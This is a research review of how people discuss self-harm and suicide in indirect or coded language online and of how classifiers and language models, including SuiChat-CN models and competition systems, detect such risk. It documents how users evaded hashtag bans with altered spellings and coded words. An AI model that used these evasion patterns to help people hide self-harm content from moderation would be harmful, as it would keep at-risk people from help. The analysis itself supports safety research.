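Some people fear that a platform will remove or hide what they write. *Digital mental health and hidden support*, a study of self-injury posts on TikTok, found no sensitive-content notices on any of them and suggests that indirect language may be the reason. This explanation is plausible but unproven. The study also reports that 82.2% of post titles didn't mention mental illness or disorder, but people often leave an illness out of a title without trying to hide anything. *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms* warns that coded wording can also make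 information less clear or prevent the people who need it from finding it.

Other writers worry more about people than about software. Many of the young people in the study by Ali and colleagues didn't want their parents to know about their self-harm. When one asked how to help a friend, another advised being careful about emailing the school counsellor, who might tell the parents. A system that alerts adults could give such teenagers another reason to speak in hints. How much each motive matters is unknown, because most of these researchers inferred motives from messages or other people's memories.

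### How vocabularies change after a restriction

The best-documented case comes from a related subject, eating disorders. In 2012 Instagram restricted hashtags that promoted them. People could still post the restricted tags, but searches no longer returned them. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) summarises a study of 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Use of the restricted tags fell, so anyone counting only those tags would have thought the policy had worked. But users had created hundreds of altered spellings of the 17 restricted terms, about 40 for each term on average.

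Posts with the new spellings drew 15 to 30% more likes and comments, and they mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community. Georgia Tech's headline claim that banning words "makes it worse" has weaker support than the finding that spellings changed. The most committed members may have been more likely to adopt the new tags, in which case the ban would have separated them from other members without making anyone worse.

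*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) used the same collection to measure how far the spellings drifted. It counted the fewest letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the original into the variant, so "koffee" is one step from "coffee" and "koffy" is three. Variants three or four steps away became more common over time. The best evidence that the restriction caused this change is that Twitter, which had no such ban, saw no comparable growth in the same period.

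Newcomers drove the use of altered spellings. Members were most likely to use them soon after joining and used them less over time. Those who stayed longer were also more likely to use them, and posts with spellings further from the original got more likes. This fits the idea that unusual spelling became a sign of commitment, although likes could also reflect which posts people could find.

Self-harm vocabulary changed in similar ways. In *Secret Society 123*, Moreno, Ton and colleagues (2016) started with one misspelled Instagram tag and found ten ambiguous ones, some of them ordinary words. Only about a third triggered a content warning. Search results for a tag used by the wider community rose from about 900,000 to more than 1.5 million, over 150 days according to *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs*. Such totals mostly go up as posts accumulate,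 but a rise of two thirds in five months is still fast.

When a community gives an ordinary word a second meaning, the word doesn't look odd the way an altered spelling does, and a platform can't flag it without also flagging everyone who uses it normally. Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues (2026), in *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos*, describe how this has continued on video platforms, where the picture, music and caption may each be harmless but combine to give a different meaning. They want people who currently see such material to help clinicians label it continuously, since research can take one to two years or more to publish. Their paper is a proposal, so it doesn't show that continuous labelling would keep up.

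Even a correctly decoded term may not indicate harm. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) used GPT-4 to summarise the descriptions of TikTok videos with coded eating-disorder hashtags, and many of the summaries were about recovery and mental health awareness. Descriptions can be more wholesome than the videos themselves, but a platform that removed everything under those tags would probably have removed many supportive videos along with the harmful ones.

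## How classifiers read a group conversation

A classifier for group chats rarely receives a whole conversation. Other software first flags a message and gathers some of the messages around it, and the classifier then labels this segment. Errors in the early steps are hard to correct later, because the classifier can't label messages it never receives. Wang and colleagues describe every step from raw chat to label for SuiChat-CN, which makes it a good example.

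### Flagging messages

Wang and colleagues collected messages sent in 20 public Chinese Telegram groups from January 2020 to June 2025. For each message they kept its ID number, sender, time and text, and a link to any earlier message it replied to. They replaced identities with codes and removed web links, emoji and messages shorter than three characters.

This cleaning loses some meaning. An emoji can be the only sign that a message is a joke, and two Chinese characters can make a complete reply, such as *yěxǔ* ("maybe"). The paper's examples include several messages that short, so the researchers may have applied the filter less strictly than they describe.

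The researchers report 258,228 messages from 1,406 users after cleaning, and 13,312 final segments. That works out to 19.4 messages per segment, exactly the average they report. Either every message ended up in exactly one segment, or the total counts only messages that were placed in a segment. The second seems more likely, because otherwise these groups, which were chosen partly for being active, averaged only about six messages a day. In that case, nobody outside the project knows how much conversation the lexicon left out.

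To build that lexicon, the researchers used a language model, GLM-4-32B, to pick out words in chat messages that might signal suicide or depression. For each word, the model also gave the writer's intended meaning and how the wording conveyed it. For "kms", these might be "kill myself" and "abbreviation". Two psychology experts then removed the false positives, which left 3,508 entries. Because the experts were checking the model's list, they were unlikely to notice words it had missed.

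### Gathering the context

When a message contains one of these entries, an algorithm builds a segment around it. Each round has three steps:

1. Add the message just before the segment, if less than five minutes separates the two.
2. Add the message just after the segment, on the same condition.
3. Add any message that something in the segment replies to, however old it is.

The algorithm repeats these steps until a round adds nothing new, the segment has at least 30 messages, or it spans at least 60 minutes. In an invented example from one evening in a small group, the only signal word is in message 5.

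| Message | Time | Content | When the algorithm adds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20:15 | Mia tells the group that she has failed an exam | Round 2, through a reply link |
| 2 | 20:52 | Sam posts a football score | Never |
| 3 | 20:59 | Sam asks who is online | Round 2 |
| 4 | 21:02 | Leo asks Mia how she is | Round 1 |
| 5 | 21:03 | Mia answers "kms" | Starting point |
| 6 | 21:04 | Sam recommends a film | Round 1 |
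| 7 | 21:07 | Leo replies to message 1, saying that Mia can retake the exam | Round 2 |
| 8 | 21:10 | Mia says it isn't about the exam and she has felt like this for months | Round 3 |
| 9 | 21:31 | Mia thanks everyone for having been kind to her | Never |

In round 1, the algorithm adds messages 4 and 6, each a minute away from message 5. In round 2, it adds messages 3 and 7, and because message 7 replies to message 1, it fetches message 1 too. In round 3, it adds message 8 but not message 2, which is seven minutes before message 3. In round 4, it finds nothing to add, because 21 minutes separate messages 8 and 9.

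The segment contains seven of the nine messages. It includes Sam's film, which has nothing to do with Mia, because the algorithm uses time and reply links but not topics. It leaves out message 9, which might be a goodbye. Message 9 also won't start its own segment, because it has no signal word.

Reply links can also cut a segment short. Suppose Mia had written message 1 at 19:45. The algorithm would still fetch it in round 2, but the segment would then span 82 minutes, from 19:45 to 21:07. This exceeds the 60-minute limit, so the algorithm would stop before it reached message 8. The classifier would receive only the messages about the failed exam, the "kms" and the friend's consolation, and could easily classify them as exaggeration. This example follows the algorithm as Wang and colleagues published it, which counts every message in the segment toward the span. Their actual program may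 handle old messages differently.

They chose the limits by trying 100 combinations on 50 hand-labelled examples and keeping the one that gave the highest macro-F1 when the language model Qwen-32B labelled the examples. With six classes, that is only about eight examples per class, so luck probably affected which combination scored highest. The five-minute limit also suits busy groups better than slow ones, where a worried friend may take half an hour to answer.

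Finally, the researchers merged overlapping segments and dropped those of extreme length. The segments contain about seven signal words on average. These words can come from several members, but each segment has only one person to assess, so a model that mixes up two speakers may describe the danger correctly but attribute it to the wrong person. The segments also include messages written after the flagged one, which a live system wouldn't have yet.

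### Asking a language model for the label

Wang and colleagues gave these segments to more than 40 language models. They instructed each model to read the segment, find the tagged message and its sender, compare what that person wrote with the definitions of the six classes, and apply the priority rule if more than one class fit. In the few-shot setting, the model also received 18 examples, three for each class. In another setting, it received the examples and the tagged message without the surrounding conversation.

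The table gives macro-F1, out of 100, for ten of the models.

| Model | Instructions only | With 18 examples | With 18 examples, flagged message only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-OSS-36B | 74.5 | 77.3 | 71.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 76.4 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5 | 74.1 | 71.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 76.3 | 72.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 69.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 69.4 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
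| GLM-5.1 | 69.5 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.0 | 68.2 | 66.7 |
| GLM-4-32B | 74.7 | 67.6 | 70.8 |

Examples usually help, but they lowered Kimi-K2's score by 3.5 points and GLM-4-32B's by seven. Kimi-K2 lost points because the examples made it less likely to flag risk, which raised its precision from 74.1 to 77.4 but lowered its recall from 80.0 to 72.9. A service that worries most about missing people at risk might prefer to use Kimi-K2 without examples.

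Newer models did not reliably do better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored almost seven points below the older DeepSeek-V3, and Kimi-K2.6 did slightly worse than Kimi-K2 with examples. General ability may matter less than how closely a model's interpretation of the six definitions matches the labellers'. Some of the older models also voted on the labels, which may have favoured models that make similar judgements.

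Wang and colleagues conclude that closed models consistently outperform open ones, whose weights anyone can download. This contradicts their own list of models, which includes Seed-OSS-36B, the best performer when models were given examples, as open. Their results table groups it with the closed models, along with several others listed as open. The distinction matters because an organisation can run an open model on its own computers and avoid sending private messages about distress to an outside company.

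The scores date from May 2026, before the strongest models of late 2026 came out. The OpenAI models tested are GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini, and Google's best is Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper lists Anthropic among the companies whose models it covers, but no Claude model appears in the results.

### Training a model on the task

Fine-tuning mattered much more than the choice of model. Wang and colleagues trained seven open models, most of them small enough to run on a single powerful computer, on labelled segments. The first two columns of scores use the full segment and the 18 examples.

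| Model | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, flagged message only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-Z1-9B | 65.8 | 86.9 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5 | 84.2 | 74.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.3 | 83.2 | 74.4 |
| Phi-4 | 61.6 | 81.7 | 78.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B | 65.7 | 80.5 | 73.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 32.5 | 79.2 | 73.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 62.1 | 64.1 | 61.2 |

GLM4-Z1-9B, which has nine billion parameters, gained 21 points and beat the best prompted model by almost ten points. Gemma-2-9B did even better without the examples, at 88.2, probably because it had already learned in training what the examples would have shown. Mistral-Small-3.2 barely improved, and the paper doesn't explain why.

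Some of the small fine-tuned models' 21-point lead over Gemini must come from learning how SuiChat-CN's labellers decide, so the lead does not show that these models understand despair better. Many of the labels depend on conventions, such as counting an ordinary insult as inducement. A prompted model has to work these out from definitions and 18 examples, while a fine-tuned model sees them applied repeatedly. Learning these conventions would be of little use to a service with different rules.

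Part of the remaining gain may be an artefact. The dataset has 13,312 segments from 1,406 users, so the average user is the subject of more than nine segments. If some of a user's segments are in the training data and others are in the test data, a model can score well by recognising how that person writes. In *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA*, Feng, Martin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem with Reddit posts by never splitting one user's posts between training and evaluation. Wang and colleagues do not describe any such separation.

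An older Chinese comparison found a much smaller benefit from fine-tuning. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Suicidal ideation data augmentation and recognition technology based on large language models*, tested whether models could tell if single statements contained suicidal ideation. ChatGLM3-6B was right 77% of the time with examples in the prompt and 81% after fine-tuning, compared with 82% for a prompted GPT-3.5. It reached 86% when the researchers added statements written by a language model to the training data. These models are long out of date, but the smaller benefit makes sense because a model has far fewer conventions to learn for a yes-or-no question than for a scheme with six classes and a priority rule.

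### Similar totals, different mistakes

A single score can hide large differences between models. The next table gives recall for each class, which is the percentage of segments in that class that a prompted model labelled correctly, using the 18 examples.

| Model | All segments | Attempt | Inducement | Plan or method | Ideation | Depression | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.9 | 73.2 | 71.4 | 89.0 | 76.1 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
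| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.5 | 44.8 | 77.4 | 92.1 | 84.8 | 79.9 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 81.8 | 84.2 | 88.2 | 76.9 | 50.0 | 75.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 72.8 | 58.2 | 58.9 | 91.7 | 86.0 | 65.5 | 77.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.4 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 89.9 | 67.3 | 42.2 | 92.0 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 60.8 | 12.1 | 48.0 | 74.8 | 75.6 | 69.0 | 86.6 |

DeepSeek-V3 scores higher than DeepSeek-R1 overall, but by less than one point. Out of 100 segments that describe an attempt, V3 would mislabel about 55 and R1 about 18. R1 does worse than V3 on depression, where it is right only half the time. For finding people who have already attempted suicide, R1 is probably the better choice despite its lower overall score.

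The irrelevant class deserves as much attention, because most conversation in an ordinary group belongs there. Out of 1,000 harmless segments, DeepSeek-V3 would wrongly give 273 some kind of risk label, compared with 80 for GLM-5.1. Volunteers reading the alerts would notice this difference between the models first.

These percentages exclude replies from which the researchers couldn't extract a label, which makes R1's 81.8% recall on attempts hard to interpret. When Wang and colleagues used the same model to help label the data, it gave no usable answer for 65% of the items. If it failed to give a usable answer as often in this test, its recall would be far lower with those cases counted as misses. Recall also doesn't measure how often R1 labels something an attempt when it isn't one.

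The researchers reviewed all 469 errors that a Gemma model made. The largest group, 205 errors, came from a category that the error analysis calls "Indicator", which appears to be the irrelevant class under another name. The model labelled 134 of these as depression or ideation. The researchers found that many were jokes or outbursts of frustration containing a signal word. Every segment reaches the classifier because it contains such a word, so a large part of the classifier's task is to separate real distress from this kind of talk.

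### What the surrounding conversation adds

When Wang and colleagues removed everything except the flagged message, 37 of 44 prompted models did worse and seven did better. The median change was a loss of 3.4 points, and the largest loss was 18.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 76.4 to 73.4, and Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 77.3 to 71.3. The seven models that improved are exceptions to their claim that losing context or signal words "universally degrades model performance".

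GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 are among the seven, but they gained just over one point each. Differences that small may be due to chance, because the paper gives only one score per model and setting. Two others, GLM-4-32B and Qwen3-32B, gained 3.2 and 5.4 points. Both had done best with the full conversation and no examples, so removing the conversation may have helped mainly by shortening a prompt that also contained 18 examples.

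All seven fine-tuned models did worse without the surrounding conversation, losing between 2.8 and 9.3 points. Gemma-2-9B fell from 83.2 to 74.4. These drops are better evidence that the conversation matters than results from prompted models, because fine-tuned models have learned what the labels mean and are less likely to fail because of the prompt. Even so, the fine-tuned GLM4-Z1-9B scored 80.6 on isolated messages, higher than any prompted model with the full conversation, so on this benchmark learning the labelling scheme helped more than seeing the conversation.

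One reason may be that context helps only with some messages. A message that spells out a plan is clear with little context, while one-word replies and possible jokes depend on the messages around them. An average over all segments understates how much context helps with these replies and jokes.

In *Triaging Casual From Critical*, Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues used private Instagram conversations between young people that Ali and colleagues had analysed. They fine-tuned DistilBERT to sort mentions of suicide or self-harm into three classes: "self" for a person's own experience, "other" for someone else's, and "hyperbole" for jokes and exaggeration. The model classified 89% of mentions correctly from single messages and 91% when it received 15 to 20 messages of the conversation.

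That two-point rise was very uneven across classes. F1 for "other" rose from 0.82 to 0.92, since a lone message often doesn't show whose experience it describes. Hyperbole stayed at 0.94. For "self", the class that matters most for safety, F1 rose only from 0.79 to 0.81. Recall on that class improved from 73% to 79%, so out of 100 real disclosures the model would miss 21 instead of 27.

The model relied heavily on friends' replies to interpret messages. In one exchange, it took a serious statement for exaggeration until it also received the other person's plea not to go through with it. In another, laughter in the surrounding messages showed that an apparent disclosure was a prank. This reliance suggests a weakness, because the model has less evidence when a person's friends respond with a joke or don't respond at all.

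Qadir and colleagues sorted 83 misclassifications by type. The model mistook a real disclosure for hyperbole in 39 of them and made the opposite error in only 15. The most common mistake was also the most dangerous, and it often involved slang.

The overall figures should be treated with care. The paper's table reverses the numbers of "self" and "hyperbole" conversations given in the text. Ali and colleagues had found far more hyperbole in the same messages, which suggests that the table is right, but the class balance remains uncertain. The researchers also expanded the collection from 2,019 to 4,106 conversations by adding copies in which they had swapped in synonyms or translated the text into German and back. The paper doesn't make clear whether all the copies stayed in the training data. If the training data included reworded versions of test conversations, the test was easier than it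 should have been.

### Reading a counselling session in order

SuiChat-CN's models receive a segment as one continuous text. In a German project, *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, Thomas, Lucht and colleagues built the order of the messages into the classifier. They studied 1,348 sessions with people aged 14 to 25 from krisenchat, a crisis service where young people can write to a counsellor.

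The system first passes each message separately through XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, which turns it into 768 numbers. A second network, called a long short-term memory network, then processes the messages in order and updates a running summary after each one. From the final summary, the last layer calculates a probability for each of three classes. The classes are "not suicidal"; "suicidal ideation", which covers a wish to be dead or thoughts of suicide without a method; and "advanced suicidal engagement", which covers everything from considering a method to an attempt.

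The classifier labeled 79% of test sessions correctly, compared with 61% for an older design that gives each word the same numbers wherever it appears. It detected almost perfectly whether a session involved suicide, but was much less reliable at separating ideation from advanced engagement. F1 was 0.98 for sessions without suicidality, 0.68 for ideation and 0.71 for advanced engagement.

The 0.98 partly reflects how the researchers chose the sessions. They read the supposedly non-suicidal sessions by hand and replaced any that showed suicidal thoughts or severe self-harm, which removed some of the most confusing cases. They also excluded sessions that were too short to assess. A counselling service is also an easier setting than a group chat, because a counsellor can ask whether someone is thinking about suicide, and the classifier doesn't have to work out which of several speakers is at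 risk.

Thomas and colleagues started with 337 test sessions and duplicated some from the rarer classes to reach 420. Duplicates add no new information, and they change the base rate, so the precision figures don't reflect what a counsellor would see in practice. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 73% to 99%, so the tool could be anything from mediocre to nearly perfect.

The probabilities were also poorly calibrated. In a well-calibrated system, about 70 of every 100 sessions given a 70% chance of ideation involve ideation. For both suicidal classes, this model's high probabilities were too low and its low probabilities were too high. The researchers say the model needs recalibration before any clinical use. Poor calibration would matter a great deal if a service used the probabilities to decide whom to answer first.

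To find out what the classifier relied on, the researchers estimated how much each word raised or lowered a prediction. References to oneself, negations and expressions of low self-esteem pointed towards ideation. Advanced engagement had similar markers, plus absolute words such as "always" or "never". But a word's effect depends on the words around it, so these markers can't serve as reliable rules.

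### Classifiers that must quote their evidence

A counsellor can check a quotation much faster than a set of word scores. The IEEE BigData Cup 2026, a research competition, required entrants to provide a quotation. The organisers supplied 1,635 labelled posts by 153 users of a Reddit support community, and held back the labels of another 378 posts for the leaderboard. The competition concerns single posts, so its systems don't have to follow a group conversation, but requiring a quotation would be useful in a chat too.

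Each system had three tasks. It had to place the post on a four-level scale: "Indicator", "Ideation", "Behavior" or "Attempt". It had to copy out the phrases that supported this level, if there were any. And it had to say which of 24 factors the post mentioned, such as hopelessness, poor social support or a reason for living. The final score combined the three:

score = 0.4 × F1 for risk level + 0.3 × F1 for phrases + 0.3 × macro-F1 for factors

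The F1 for risk level is an average that gives common levels more weight. A phrase counts as correct if it contains the annotators' phrase or is part of it, within a length limit that stops a system from scoring well by quoting the whole post.

The scale limits what we can learn from the results about indirect wording. Feng and colleagues report that the lowest level, "Indicator", means no explicit mention of suicide, while "Ideation" requires an explicit mention. A farewell that only hints at suicide could therefore belong in the lowest level, and a system that recognised it as suicidal would score lower.

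Feng and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. They left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones, which needs much less memory. Averaging the two versions' risk-level probabilities worked better than using either version alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes. To select evidence, they trained five copies of the larger version on different parts of the data and kept a phrase only if at least two copies produced it. The whole system scored 0.7738.

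Feng and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, which is newer than any OpenAI model in SuiChat-CN. On the 24 factors, GPT-5.4 with prompts reached a macro-F1 of 0.619, while fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 reached between 0.70 and 0.73. Feng and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly. They chose the best prompt for each factor on the same posts they used for scoring, which inflates GPT-5.4's score. But GPT-5.4 worked from definitions in a US manual for recording violent deaths, while the Qwen models had definitions written for the competition's factors. With those definitions, Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.651 even without training. GPT-5.4's low score may therefore reflect its instructions more than its abilities.

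Smaller models came close to larger ones in classifying the risk level. In *Beyond Risk Prediction* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, scored 0.809, compared with 0.840 for the two large Qwen models together. Both figures come from cross-validation, in which each post is classified by models that weren't trained on it. The two teams divided the posts differently, so the gap is approximate.

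Hu and colleagues also tested how much text the model should receive. Raising the limit from 384 to 640 tokens (words or pieces of words) increased recall on attempts from 0.588 to 0.693, which meant finding 12 more of the 114 attempts in the data. But only 43 of the 1,635 posts were longer than 384 tokens, so some of the gain may have come from chance differences in training. When the researchers used the longer limit only for those 43 posts and a stronger set of models for the rest, they found just two more attempts than with the shorter limit for every post.

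To find evidence, the system looks for phrases around words related to suicide, and a second model decides which to keep. The F1 for phrases was 0.7605. This approach suits explicit posts, but the system is unlikely to quote a hint that has no such word nearby. It also suppresses all evidence for posts it places at the lowest risk level, so a person checking its output would see no sign that it had missed something.

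The system in *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (Li, Li and Gao, 2026) can't invent quotations, because it lists possible phrases by their exact position in the post, scores each one and keeps the best. It can still choose a bad phrase. The system, built on the newer Qwen3.8-27B, scored 0.7627 overall and came ninth.

Li and colleagues point out that their risk model has access to the entire post, so even a phrase it quotes exactly may not be what caused its prediction. A system might quote a sentence about wanting to die when the deciding factor was a mention of a hospital two lines earlier. The quotation would still help a counsellor judge the post, but the counsellor couldn't tell from it that the system was likely to raise the same alarm about anyone who mentions a hospital.

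## Is indirect wording harder to detect than explicit wording?

Researchers who study suicidal language online often assume that it is. The usual argument has three steps:

1. People at high risk of suicide often use indirect wording.
2. Language models recognise risk mainly from explicit words.
3. So language models miss many of the people at high risk.

Even if the first two claims are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because an indirect word can be as good a cue as an explicit one. A model that has often seen "kms" in its training text may recognise it as easily as "suicide". Settling the question requires comparing how well models detect suicide risk in indirect and explicit messages that are otherwise similar, and few researchers have tried.

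"Harder to detect" could mean that models miss more people when the wording is indirect, or that they make more mistakes of every kind. The evidence that they miss more people is stronger.

### How often people at risk speak indirectly

The most specific figures come from SuiChat-CN. In its high-risk segments (those labelled ideation, plan or attempt), Wang and colleagues found indirect signals 2.3 times as often as explicit ones. They found only indirect signals in 37.6% of these segments, so a search for explicit words alone would have missed those segments.

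These figures depend heavily on which words the researchers counted. They used 442 entries from their lexicon, 390 indirect and 52 explicit, which covered 29% of the lexicon's indirect entries but only 2% of its explicit ones. The list had 7.5 times as many indirect words as explicit ones, so it is unsurprising that indirect words turned up more often in total. The average explicit word on the list appeared about three times as often as the average indirect one.

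A segment with "only indirect signals" could also contain an explicit word that wasn't among the 52. The true share of purely indirect segments could therefore be well below 37.6%, though counting the other explicit words would change little if those 52 are the most common. There is also no matching ratio for low-risk segments, so the figures don't show that people at high risk speak more indirectly than other members of the same groups.

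Evidence from outside these groups is limited. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, describe indirect, ambiguous and gradual disclosure as characteristic of adolescents, but the chatbot tests they reviewed used simulated teenagers, and none examined real conversations between young people and chatbots. Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, cite an older finding that 78% of patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their final conversations. That finding concerns denial rather than indirect wording, and a classifier that could interpret every euphemism would still be unable to detect risk from a plain "no".

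It seems safe to accept that indirect wording is common among people at risk. How common it is remains uncertain.

### What happens when the signal words disappear

Wang and colleagues tested how much models depend on signal words by masking every suicide-related one. Each model otherwise received the usual 18 labelled examples and the whole segment, so the fair comparison is with the run that used the same 18 examples without masking. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100 for seven of the 44 prompted models.

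| Model | Signal words visible | Signal words hidden | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 71.1 | 75.1 | +4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.1 | 76.3 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 72.0 | 70.1 | −1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.4 | 74.5 | −1.9 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 77.3 | 74.2 | −3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.1 | 68.9 | −6.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.3 | 33.2 | −23.1 |

Of the 44 models, 34 did worse and ten did better. The median change was a loss of about two points, compared with 3.4 points when the researchers removed the surrounding conversation. Some of the small gains and losses are probably chance. Still, DeepSeek-R1's score went up, when it should have dropped sharply if the model had depended heavily on these words.

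Before fine-tuning, a few models scored much lower when the signal words were hidden, and Gemma-2-9B dropped the most. After fine-tuning, it scored 83.2 with the words visible and 85.1 with them hidden. Of the seven fine-tuned models, four lost between 2.6 and 6.6 points when the words were hidden, and three gained slightly. Much of the information in a signal word must therefore be available elsewhere in the segment, for instance in a friend's frightened reply.

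Wang and colleagues take the losses in recall as a sign of "reliance on explicit surface cues". The experiment can't show this, because the masking hid both explicit and indirect words, and losing either or both could have lowered a model's recall. If most of GPT-5's loss came from hidden code words, that would mean GPT-5 could interpret the code words and was using them to detect risk, rather than relying on explicit cues.

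Two separate runs would have been more informative, one masking only the explicit words and the other only the indirect ones. Even then, masking a word differs from replacing it with a euphemism, because masking removes information that a euphemism still expresses in a form the model may or may not understand.

### Accuracy on mostly explicit and mostly indirect segments

An appendix to the SuiChat-CN paper contains a more direct test. Wang and colleagues counted the words that signal risk in 4,619 segments from their validation set, separating explicit words from indirect or euphemistic ones, which they call "jargon." They classified 1,576 segments as "jargon-dominant" because they had more indirect words than explicit ones, and 1,347 as "non-jargon-dominant" because they had more explicit ones. They left out the other 1,696, which had equal numbers or neither kind.

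They then pooled predictions from 22 models that had received the 18 examples. The models correctly classified 68.3% of the mostly explicit segments and 66.9% of the mostly indirect ones. If wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about 12% of the time (p = 0.12). The overall results therefore give little evidence that indirect wording is harder to classify.

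Splitting the results by class gives a different pattern. In this table, a positive difference means the models did better on indirect wording.

| True class | Mostly explicit, % correct | Mostly indirect, % correct | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 68.1 | 80.9 | +12.7 |
| Depression | 70.1 | 54.2 | −15.9 |
| Ideation | 73.9 | 77.4 | +3.5 |
| Plan or method | 84.4 | 85.0 | +0.6 |
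| Attempt | 57.6 | 44.5 | −13.1 |
| Inducement | 54.2 | 68.4 | +14.2 |

The four large differences remained statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. Two favour explicit wording and two favour indirect, so they nearly cancel out in the pooled figures. If every class counted equally, the average would be 68.1% for explicit wording and 68.4% for indirect wording. The small lead for explicit wording in the pooled figures therefore depends on how many segments of each class were in each group.

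For attempts, the difference is large enough to matter. The models would mislabel 424 of 1,000 mostly explicit segments about an attempt and 555 of 1,000 mostly indirect ones, which is 131 more. Some of those 131 would still raise an alarm, because an attempt mislabelled as a plan is flagged as serious danger. A service would miss the person completely only if the model labelled the segment "irrelevant", and the accuracy figures don't show how often that happened.

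The significance tests also somewhat overstate the evidence because they treat each prediction as independent. On average, about four models judged each segment, and models tend to get the same cases wrong. The gap on attempts is still probably real. If the classes were equal in size, a 13-point difference would be nearly three times its standard error even if the repeated judgements added no information.

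### Misses and false alarms

The table may mean that indirect words cause misses and explicit words cause false alarms. The models did worse on attempts when the wording was indirect. They would also wrongly give a risk label to 319 of every 1,000 harmless segments (the irrelevant class) with mostly explicit wording, compared with 191 of every 1,000 with mostly indirect wording. In the error analysis of Gemma, many false alarms were jokes and outbursts that contained a signal word, which also fits this reading.

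If this is right, models may be no worse at telling danger from harmless talk when the wording is indirect, and may only require stronger evidence before choosing a risk label. The average of the results for attempts and irrelevant segments is about 63% for both kinds of wording, which fits this explanation. A service could partly correct for the problem by telling the model to be more sensitive, though this would cause more false alarms. An inability to understand indirect wording would be much harder to fix.

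Other results in the table don't fit this reading well. Models did slightly better on ideation when the wording was indirect, and much better on inducement, where the theory predicts more misses. Explicit words about death may make a model mistake the person posting abuse for someone who wants to die, which would explain the inducement result, but nobody has tested this.

The result for depression, which covers low mood without suicidal thoughts, is also ambiguous. If other members are using code words for suicide, a model may wrongly raise the label to ideation. This false alarm would count against the model as much as labeling the segment irrelevant. The theory fits three of the six classes reasonably well, but it fits one of those three only if the errors are mostly missed risk rather than false alarms.

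### Why SuiChat-CN may make indirect wording look too easy

Wang and colleagues tell each model in the instructions which message contains the signal word, so they test only whether it can judge the risk with that information. In a real group chat, the model would first have to notice that an ordinary-looking word might be a code.

The dataset also contains only codes that somebody already knew, because a word missing from the lexicon could not start a segment. Neither could a hint in everyday words, such as a polite goodbye. The "mostly indirect" segments are therefore limited to indirect talk that a language model had decoded at least once. Wang and colleagues also excluded disputed cases, which may have removed more of the hard ones.

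The sorting is also crude, because it counts words across the whole segment. If one member writes plainly that she wants to die while three others chat in coded wording, the segment counts as mostly indirect, although the only message that matters is explicit. Such mistakes mix the two groups and probably make the effect of wording look smaller than it is.

A test of coded language in general gives some idea of how models perform when the coded expression isn't pointed out to them. Firoozfar and colleagues asked three 2026 models whether a post contained any coded expression and to mark any they found. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5.4 recognised 80% of the English posts with altered spellings, 65% of those with sound-based substitutions, 59% of those with abbreviations and 56% of those in which an ordinary word had a second meaning. When the researchers added a description of their 11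 mechanisms of coded language to the prompt, these figures rose to 94%, 76%, 72% and 71%.

The models did much worse on Chinese text. The researchers tested them on 800 of the restaurant and shop reviews from the study by Wan and colleagues, about half of which contained coded expressions. The next table shows the share of these expressions that each model detected.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | With the 11 mechanisms described |
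|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9% | 24% |

With ordinary instructions, two of these recent models missed about nine in ten coded expressions. Complaints about a meal are very different from messages about suicide, and a model may detect more hidden meanings when its instructions mention danger. Even so, recognising a code that someone has already marked, as in SuiChat-CN, is clearly much easier than finding it.

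Firoozfar and colleagues also trained two simple classifiers, which learn from words and letter patterns, and tested them on codes that weren't in their training data. Both classified about 68% of the English posts correctly, whereas calling every post uncoded would have been right for 55%. The language models, given ordinary instructions and no training on the task, classified 79% to 82% correctly. Large language models therefore depend less on known codes than a word list or a simple classifier does, although they still miss many coded posts.

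### Texts with no telltale words

Researchers can't use SuiChat-CN to test detection of implicit ideation, in which the writer neither mentions death nor uses coded language. They have mostly used DeepSuiMind, Li and colleagues' collection of model-written texts, instead. Song and colleagues tested detection directly on a version with 1,605 texts. For comparison, they used Reddit posts, half from a support forum and half from a forum for teenagers. They labeled every support-forum post suicidal and every teenage-forum post harmless. Most of the posts labeled suicidal were explicit.

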